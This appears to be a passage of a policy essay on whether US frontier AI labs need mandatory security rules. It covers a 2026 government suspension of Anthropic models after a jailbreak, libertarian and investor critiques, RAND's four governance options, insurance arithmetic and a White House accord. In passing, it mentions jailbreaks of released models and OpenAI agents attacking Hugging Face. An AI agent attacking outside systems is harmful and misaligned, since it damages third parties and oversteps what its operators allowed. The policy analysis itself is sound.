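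The letter's case is stronger for Fable than for Mythos 5. Stamos conceded that Mythos was probably the best model for finding software flaws and was especially good at writing working attacks. But Amazon had not claimed that it got Fable to produce the full chains of attacks that Mythos could. Stamos also thought Anthropic was partly to blame for the trouble because it had presented Mythos as far beyond every other model.

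Stamos suggested that officials may have been worried about cybersecurity and overreacted to something they didn't fully understand, or may have wanted an excuse to punish a company that had "not bent the knee". The quarrel with the Pentagon makes punishment plausible. But OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 models after a reported White House request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one disfavoured firm.

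Officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June. Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, had led private negotiations with the government, and Fable returned with tighter safeguards. The administration didn't explain what had made the model safe enough. In September Lutnick said that Anthropic had "gotten religion" and repaired its relationship with the government. The remark was about the company's attitude rather than a technical standard, so it supports critics who think that approval depended partly on that attitude.

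### Cato on licensing in disguise

Londoño (2026) gave the fullest libertarian analysis of the episode in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the Cato Institute. He called the supposedly voluntary review "a licensing system in disguise". He argued that the administration needs only some legal tool, such as export controls or a supply chain designation, to retaliate against a lab whenever it likes, and that other labs will see this and submit to the tests.

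Londoño thinks approval systems like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines are deeply flawed, and he expects an AI version to punish companies that politicians dislike. Yet he thinks the White House's approach may be worse. The FDA has an established process and must tie its decisions to specific risks on technical grounds, so companies can predict them to some extent. Even under a strict AI system created by Congress, officials would have to publish their reasons and let companies appeal. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private over evidence that the public learned about from journalists.

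He writes that companies refusing the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, which goes further than the case supports, because Anthropic hadn't refused. By its own account, it had worked with the government for weeks before Fable's launch to test the safeguards. Other officials, who had taken no part in those tests, then heard about the jailbreak. The episode shows that taking part gave a lab no protection, which is at least as bad for a company trying to plan a release as punishment for refusing.

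In August, the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026) responded to reports that the White House would not publish its framework for the voluntary tests. Londoño asked how people could trust a result when only the participating companies might know what the government had tested.

### The investors who backed Trump

Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed Trump partly to prevent government control of AI. In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (29 June 2026), Mike Masnick argued that Trump had imposed that control himself. He quoted their July 2024 podcast, on which they recalled a three-hour dinner with Trump, cited a platform that promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI, and complained that Biden had never met them. Masnick concluded that they had always cared more about access and power than about policy.

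Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) found that senior White House officials regularly called a16z before any other outsider when considering moves that could affect AI companies. This access doesn't establish Masnick's claim about motive, because a firm that sincerely wanted lighter regulation would also seek meetings with the people who write it. Other investors were also fighting the administration's plans. Sacks, a venture investor, had stopped the May order because he feared the review would become compulsory.

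Masnick's charge is a stronger criticism of the investors' judgement of Trump than of their argument. If a government elected with their support still shut down a leading model on secret grounds, they have more reason to fear such powers, whoever holds them. The charge does count against relying on a friendly president as a safeguard. In September Trump said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president", which is a standard that a lab can't read in advance or appeal against.

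On the 2024 podcast, Horowitz argued that government should regulate problems when they start to happen and not anticipate them. That preference may also have contributed to the kind of intervention he dislikes, because a government that follows it has to improvise when a problem arrives. On 26 May, while the executive order was still on hold, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that abandoning it would leave what Dean Ball called an "opaque and essentially lawless" system of private requests, and that a crisis would then lead to overreach. The Fable directive came 17 days later. Trump had signed the order by then, however, so an orderly voluntary process on paper was not enough to prevent the directive.

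### What the case shows about a security mandate

The Fable case concerned access to a released model. Officials objected to what users could get it to do, and the published accounts contain no claim that anyone had stolen its weights or was about to. The government acted under existing export-control powers, not a lab-security statute. Opponents of a mandate therefore can't cite the directive as an example of what a mandate does.

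It is better evidence about how officials behave when they have broad discretion over a lab on national security grounds. The officials gave no specific reasons, the company couldn't sell its best models without their consent, and it got that consent through private talks. These are the last three steps of the argument for fearing state control. Someone designing a security mandate should expect officials to use a vague power in much the same way.

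But the case also shows that blocking a mandate doesn't prevent state intervention. Anthropic had no statutory duty to reach a particular security level, and the government took its models off the market anyway. The strength of the objection depends on how much power a mandate would add. A duty to encrypt weights and pass an audit would add little to the power of a government that can already suspend a model worldwide. A clearance system could add more, because it would let officials influence every hiring decision as well as act in an emergency.

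The directive gave a brief example of that when Anthropic's foreign employees lost the right overnight to use two of the models their company had built. Strict security rules could have a similar but permanent effect if they let only citizens or people with clearances near the weights. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

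Fear of state control can also make security worse. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, point out that a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in its next model may hesitate to tell an administration that might overreact. Labs may hesitate to report break-ins for the same reason. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about its 2023 intrusion, when it had much less to fear. If a lab must report a theft to officials who can close it down, some executives will be tempted not to look hard for one. A mandate could reduce this problem by having labs report to a body that can investigate but not punish. Leicht mentions the National Transportation Safety Board as a model, because it can demand evidence about accidents but has no direct regulatory authority.

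### Statutory limits on discretion

Supporters of mandatory rules reply that a good statute would reduce officials' discretion. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the government already has an informal veto over which models reach the market. He wants Congress to replace it with mandatory review that is as transparent as practical, and he wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited and reversible where possible. He points out that GPT-5.5 had abilities similar to Fable's but received no such order, and says that a system that treats similar models differently will lose the public's trust.

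People who disagree about regulation agree with part of this conclusion. Londoño asks Congress for a "statutorily bound regime" that applies only to significant risks and subjects regulators to oversight. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. Both were discussing model releases, but the same limits could apply to lab security. A law could name the protections a lab must have, set deadlines for inspectors, require written reasons and let a court review any penalty quickly.

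A security standard can be public even if an inspector's findings about a particular lab have to stay confidential. RAND's five levels and the SL5 task force's draft are both public. Companies have much less basis for contesting a result on the NSA's classified test, because they may not know exactly what they failed.

A statute limits the government only if officials can't bypass it with other powers. If Congress passed careful rules for lab security but left export controls and supply chain designations as they are, a president could still issue another Fable directive. The new law might help a lab in court by providing an official finding that its security was adequate, but the older powers would remain. To remove them, Congress would have to make the new process the only way to restrict a model for the reasons the law covers, a kind of limit that presidents rarely welcome.

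Critics also expect statutory powers to grow. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, relies on private auditors called independent verification organisations. According to Sexton, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton concedes that if Congress gave the power over releases directly to the executive, this administration or a later one could "weaponize" it for purposes other than safety.

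The government restricted a model within days of promising not to require permission, which Sacks could claim proved him right about voluntary review. But the directive relied on powers that existed before the order, so it isn't evidence that the order expanded. It shows that the disclaimer in section 3(c) was narrow, because the disclaimer only prevented anyone from treating that section as a licensing law and left every other power untouched.

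### Leicht's position between the camps

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, shares the critics' fear of state control but doubts that anyone can prevent governments from taking more power over AI. In *Locked Down*, written in the summer of 2026, he calls his outlook "optimistic fatalism". He thinks that because the risks are real and governments have the means to act, opponents should try to divide the power that security brings.

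Leicht expects state control to increase in small steps. Officials overreach, critics force a partial retreat, and some of the new control remains. He names model theft, misuse and distillation as threats that will bring restrictions. In his account, a lab will tell officials that its data centres are probably secure enough, but intelligence officials will want more certainty. Companies may then need permission to host a model, release one or export its weights. He argues that advanced AI could make such control last, because a government could use it to monitor chips and watch for rival developers.

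Leicht agrees with accelerationists that secret decisions about access will deny people much of AI's benefit. He also agrees with people worried about AI safety that intelligence agencies would push out independent experts. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. He thinks many people would have felt much worse if an intelligence agency had investigated instead. He sees the beginnings of a coalition between the two camps, since both have reason to distrust centralised power.

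His proposals would keep civilian agencies involved, protect whistleblowers and build up outside evaluators who are better at testing models than the NSA. He also wants Congress to legislate soon, and supports the FRONTIER Act. He argues that laws passed late, in response to a crisis, often give the executive more power than laws passed early. His example is the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed in a hurry after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This answers part of the objection that statutory powers grow, because waiting may lead to a worse statute rather than to none.

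Leicht admits that none of his proposals is "government-proof" against officials determined to take control. He is relying on there being many officials who, he thinks, would rather not be responsible for AI and would accept help. Sexton notes that outside evaluators could become rubber stamps because the labs would pay them, and that they would find it harder than a government agency to get classified information. The second problem is greatest for theft by foreign states, because the intelligence agencies know most about those states' methods of attack and control how much anyone else is told.

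## What opponents would have instead of a mandate

Most opponents of a security mandate still want government to do something about AI. They would rather it study dangerous models, buy secure products, punish people who use AI to do harm, or leave courts and insurers to make careless companies pay. These policies may be good for other reasons, but they can replace a mandate only if they make labs harder to steal from.

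### a16z's federal roadmap

The most detailed alternative from investors is a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a nine-point plan for Congress. Under the plan, the government would punish harmful uses of AI using existing criminal, civil rights and consumer protection law, and would give agencies the money and technical experts to bring cases. A federal technical office would test models for capabilities that matter to national security, such as helping with biological weapons or evading human control. Exceptions to antitrust law would let AI companies warn one another about people who misuse models for cybercrime.

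None of the nine points sets a security standard for labs. Stealing trade secrets is already a crime, as Linwei Ding's conviction shows. The threat of prison may deter an employee who lives in the United States, but an intelligence officer working from abroad has little to fear from an American court.

The testing office wouldn't protect anything either, but it could show which models most need protection. Independent tests of what models can do would also be better evidence of how much a theft could harm outsiders than a lab's claims about its own products.

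The antitrust exceptions would cover misuse of models, not break-ins at labs. Congress could easily extend them to break-ins, and that would help. If intruders used a new trick against one lab, a quick warning might stop them from using it against another.

a16z also proposes a national rule on transparency, which it compares to nutrition labels on food. Developers of the more powerful models would disclose who built a model, when they released it, what it is for, which languages it supports and similar facts. The list doesn't include how they protect the weights, so it asks for less than California's SB 53 does. a16z also wants Congress to take the lead on regulating model development and the states to police harmful uses. SB 53's security clause concerns development, so a federal law on these lines could well override it. Labs might then have fewer legal security duties than they have now.

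The firm argues that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk" in cybersecurity, because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. This argument is more plausible for a model everyone can use than for a stolen one, because a spy who takes an unreleased model gets it before most defenders do.

### Andreessen's June 2026 post

Marc Andreessen returned to regulation in a long post on X in June 2026. Coinlive, citing the news outlet Odaily, described it as satire that contrasts two exaggerated stories. In the first, regulation smothers garage startups and limits the building of computing infrastructure. Andreessen joked that if America's AI regulators had governed earlier generations, they would have banned horse-drawn carriages. In the second, regulation brings order and safety, along with a vast compliance industry, stronger government oversight and social redistribution. According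 to Odaily, he didn't settle on a single conclusion.

The post therefore doesn't show whether Andreessen would count basic lab security as good regulation. He praised regulation ironically, and neither story, as Coinlive summarises it, mentions model theft. He stated his general view more clearly in *Beyond P(doom)*, a conversation a16z published later that month (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), where he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional rather than technological and named regulation as one cause. A person could believe that and still accept a narrow duty to encrypt weights.

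### RAND's four options

The RAND report by Mitch and colleagues is more useful here, because it compares ways of governing lab security itself. The strictest of its four options is a set of government-enforced standards. Congress would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, into a regulator with a five-member board. Its requirements would depend on how much computing a developer used to train a model:

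| Training operations | Main duties |
|---|---|
| More than 10^26 | A plan to withstand foreign states; regular audits; break-in tests run by the government |
| 10^23 to 10^26 | A plan to meet baseline standards; yearly audits |
| Fewer than 10^23 | Registration of models; the developer certifies that it meets baseline standards |

Developers would have to report serious incidents, including unauthorised access and data theft, within 72 hours. This duty to report theft is much broader than SB 53's. Mitch and colleagues suggest aiming for roughly SL3 and SL4, so even this option falls below SL5.

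The lowest tier would probably alarm a16z because it has no minimum size. Mitch and colleagues say elsewhere that the scheme covers models above risk thresholds, so they may not intend to include every small developer, but a legislature that copied the tiers as written would include them.

The second option uses the government's power as a customer. Under new guidance from the White House budget office, procurement rules would require developers to pass an outside security assessment before federal agencies could use their models. This wouldn't need a new law. Its main aim is to prevent tampering with models that officials rely on, but it would also cover unauthorised access to weights.

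Under the third option, developers would form a consortium, agree on standards and hire outside auditors to check each member's compliance. The consortium would list certified members in a public register and could remove those that failed to meet the standards.

The fourth alternative is self-regulation with government help. Labs would choose their own protections, while the government helped to write standards, shared intelligence about attackers, tested labs' defences and gave labs more access to its programmes for vetting staff.

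Mitch and colleagues rated the options as follows:

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

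On these ratings, an opponent of mandates should prefer certification to self-regulation, because it rates better on security and compliance and the same on burden. But the two tie on burden only because the scale is coarse. Mitch and colleagues also write that self-regulation imposes no burdens at all, which can't be true of certification.

The fourth option could still do more against theft than anything in a16z's roadmap. Testers from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA already test defence contractors' security for free. A lab that invited them in would learn where a skilled attacker could enter, though the lab with the weakest security might not invite them.

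Fines may add less to the first option than one would expect. Mitch and colleagues suggest penalties starting at $10 million for the worst violations, plus perhaps $5 million for each day they continue, capped at, for example, 2 per cent of annual revenue. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, the cap would be $400 million. In the earlier illustration of underinvestment, raising security spending to the level best for society left the lab $320 million worse off. A $400 million fine would change that lab's decision only if it saw at least an 80 per cent chance of having to pay. The regulator's power to halt training or deployment would be a much stronger threat, but critics of state control fear that power most.

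### What the ratings rest on

The ratings are judgements based on case studies of American security regimes, a review of published work and 17 interviews. Mitch and colleagues count seven regimes in the text but list eight in their overview, and their later comparison leaves out FedRAMP, the programme for cloud providers. They found little public data on how secure the regulated companies were, so they drew no firm conclusions about which kind of regime protects best. A "high" rating for security reflects the security they expect a well-run regulator to achieve.

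The interviews took place between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Relatively few interviewees worked at an AI lab at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration. The questions covered which protections labs find hard to build and where government could help, so the answers bear more directly on the fourth option than on the choice between all four.

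The case studies contain evidence for both sides. The North American Electric Reliability Council, an industry group, ran voluntary standards for the power grid for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them. The council itself asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. This is a discouraging precedent for voluntary certification, especially since power companies share a grid and can all suffer from one member's failure, while a lab may lose nothing when a rival is robbed.

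Government programmes have also done badly. The office that enforces the health privacy law HIPAA lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, was so slow that some agencies used services it hadn't approved. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without revising its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and its authority to enforce the programme expired in 2023.

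An opponent could reasonably argue that Mitch and colleagues rated an ideal regulator rather than one like these. The best reply is that there are few frontier labs, so a small staff could get to know each one well, whereas HIPAA covers a whole industry of hospitals, insurers and other companies. But the regulator's rules could still go out of date, and AI changes much faster than chemical plants do.

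### Liability and insurance

In principle, liability could replace much of a mandate by making labs pay for harm to outsiders. Under strict liability, a lab would pay for the harm caused by a stolen model even if it had been careful, so it would have a reason to take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. Under negligence law, victims would have to show that the lab failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. A court would then have to decide what security is reasonable, the same question free-market economists doubt a regulator can answer.

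a16z would keep negligence suits but have judges consider whether a company took good-faith precautions in line with best practice for its industry and size. This could reward a lab for adopting a recognised security standard. The allowance for size makes less sense for model weights than for most property, since a small lab's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

Insurance would turn the risk of a future lawsuit into a bill the lab has to pay now. In the earlier illustration, a theft would cost outsiders $48 billion, and an extra $400 million of security cuts the yearly risk of theft from 5 to 1 per cent. Suppose the lab is strictly liable and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

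| Terms of the insurance | Premium at 5% risk | Premium at 1% risk | Saving from better security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover; victims trace every theft | $2.4 billion | $480 million | $1.92 billion |
| Full cover; victims trace one theft in ten | $240 million | $48 million | $192 million |
| Cover up to $1 billion; victims trace every theft | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| Cover up to $1 billion; victims trace one theft in ten | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |

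In the first case, the lab would willingly spend the $400 million. The spending would also reduce the lab's own expected losses by $80 million, but in the other three cases the two savings together would be less than $400 million. The lab would still owe whatever its insurance policy didn't cover, but it could pay only until it ran out of money.

If victims could trace every theft, the insurance policy would have to cover at least $8 billion before lower premiums and the lab's own savings paid for the full improvement. If they could trace only one in ten, it would have to cover $80 billion, which is more than the theft would cost. Untraced theft is therefore a harder problem than too little insurance, because a law could make labs buy more coverage, but that wouldn't make a lab pay for a theft that nobody connects to it.

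An insurer has some advantages over a government inspector. It loses money if it misjudges a lab's security, it can inspect the lab in confidence, and it can refuse to renew the policy. But insurers normally set prices from a record of past claims, and no such record exists for stolen frontier weights. They would have to rely on the same kind of expert judgement as RAND. They could also exclude attacks by foreign states, the main threat a mandate is meant to address.

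The market alternative also faces a political difficulty, because the investors who prefer markets to regulators have opposed much of the liability it needs to work. According to Fortune (2024), a16z's Martin Casado objected to SB 1047 because he feared that making AI developers liable would be like policing software developers. He said it was "maybe" worth doing for AI, but called it a break with 30 to 40 years of policy. Liability for carelessly losing secret weights would be much narrower than the bill's, and it wouldn't affect developers who chose to publish their weights.

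Legislators can also reward good practice with protection from lawsuits. Matt Perault of a16z objected to a version of this in a California bill, SB 813. The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* summarises his concern that qualifying could cost so much that only the biggest companies would get the protection. The podcast's host thought the point worth testing but hadn't studied it in depth. If Perault is right, a voluntary scheme can favour large firms much as a compulsory one can.

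### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, the critic of open-weight models, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan take a middle position in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which they wrote before Ball joined the White House. They argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies, whatever models they build. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

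Security is one of their reasons. If a developer guards a powerful training method badly, a foreign adversary could steal it and build advanced models of its own. A rule about how developers handle particular models wouldn't apply, because the method isn't part of any one model. Such a rule would also miss a failure to vet new employees who might sabotage the company's systems. Legislators could try to list the secret methods that need protection, but adversaries might learn from the list what to look for. A duty on the company as a whole wouldn't require such a list, and could cover the research ideas that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice mostly leave out.

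Ball and Ramakrishnan also think training computation is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computation used to produce artificial training data. RAND's illustrative tiers have the same weakness, since a small but very capable model might not have to be secured against foreign states.

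A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that an evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They have a weaker answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities spread to developers that spend far less. They argue that regulating large companies would still be necessary in that case, but might not be enough.

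A spending threshold is also an imperfect measure of the risk of theft. A lab that spent $3 billion on research in 2026 and $800 million a year afterwards would no longer have the duty in 2028, even if its old weights were still worth stealing. Legislators could fix this by keeping the duty for as long as a company holds models above a certain capability, but that would bring back the need to measure what models can do.

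The proposal specifies which companies a law should cover but leaves open what it should require of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think some transparency requirement is warranted. They also describe stricter options without endorsing them, such as a chief risk officer who reports to the board, independent auditors, or the licences, inspections and staff clearances of the nuclear industry. The law's effect on theft would depend almost entirely on which requirements it included. They expect to disagree about some of these requirements, and they already disagree about whether regulation should replace ordinary liability or make use of it.

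### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

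The accord resembles the self-regulation in RAND's fourth option, with an outside check added. That check could help against theft, because an auditor can examine what a lab can't safely publish. Its value depends largely on whether the audit covers the security of weights, what standard the auditor applies, and who learns of a failure. An auditor who only confirms that a company follows its own policy would add little if the policy is weak.

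Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The accord was then five days old, too new for anyone to judge whether the companies were complying. A company that ignored it would face no legal penalty, although the administration had shown with Fable 5 that it could act against a lab under other powers.
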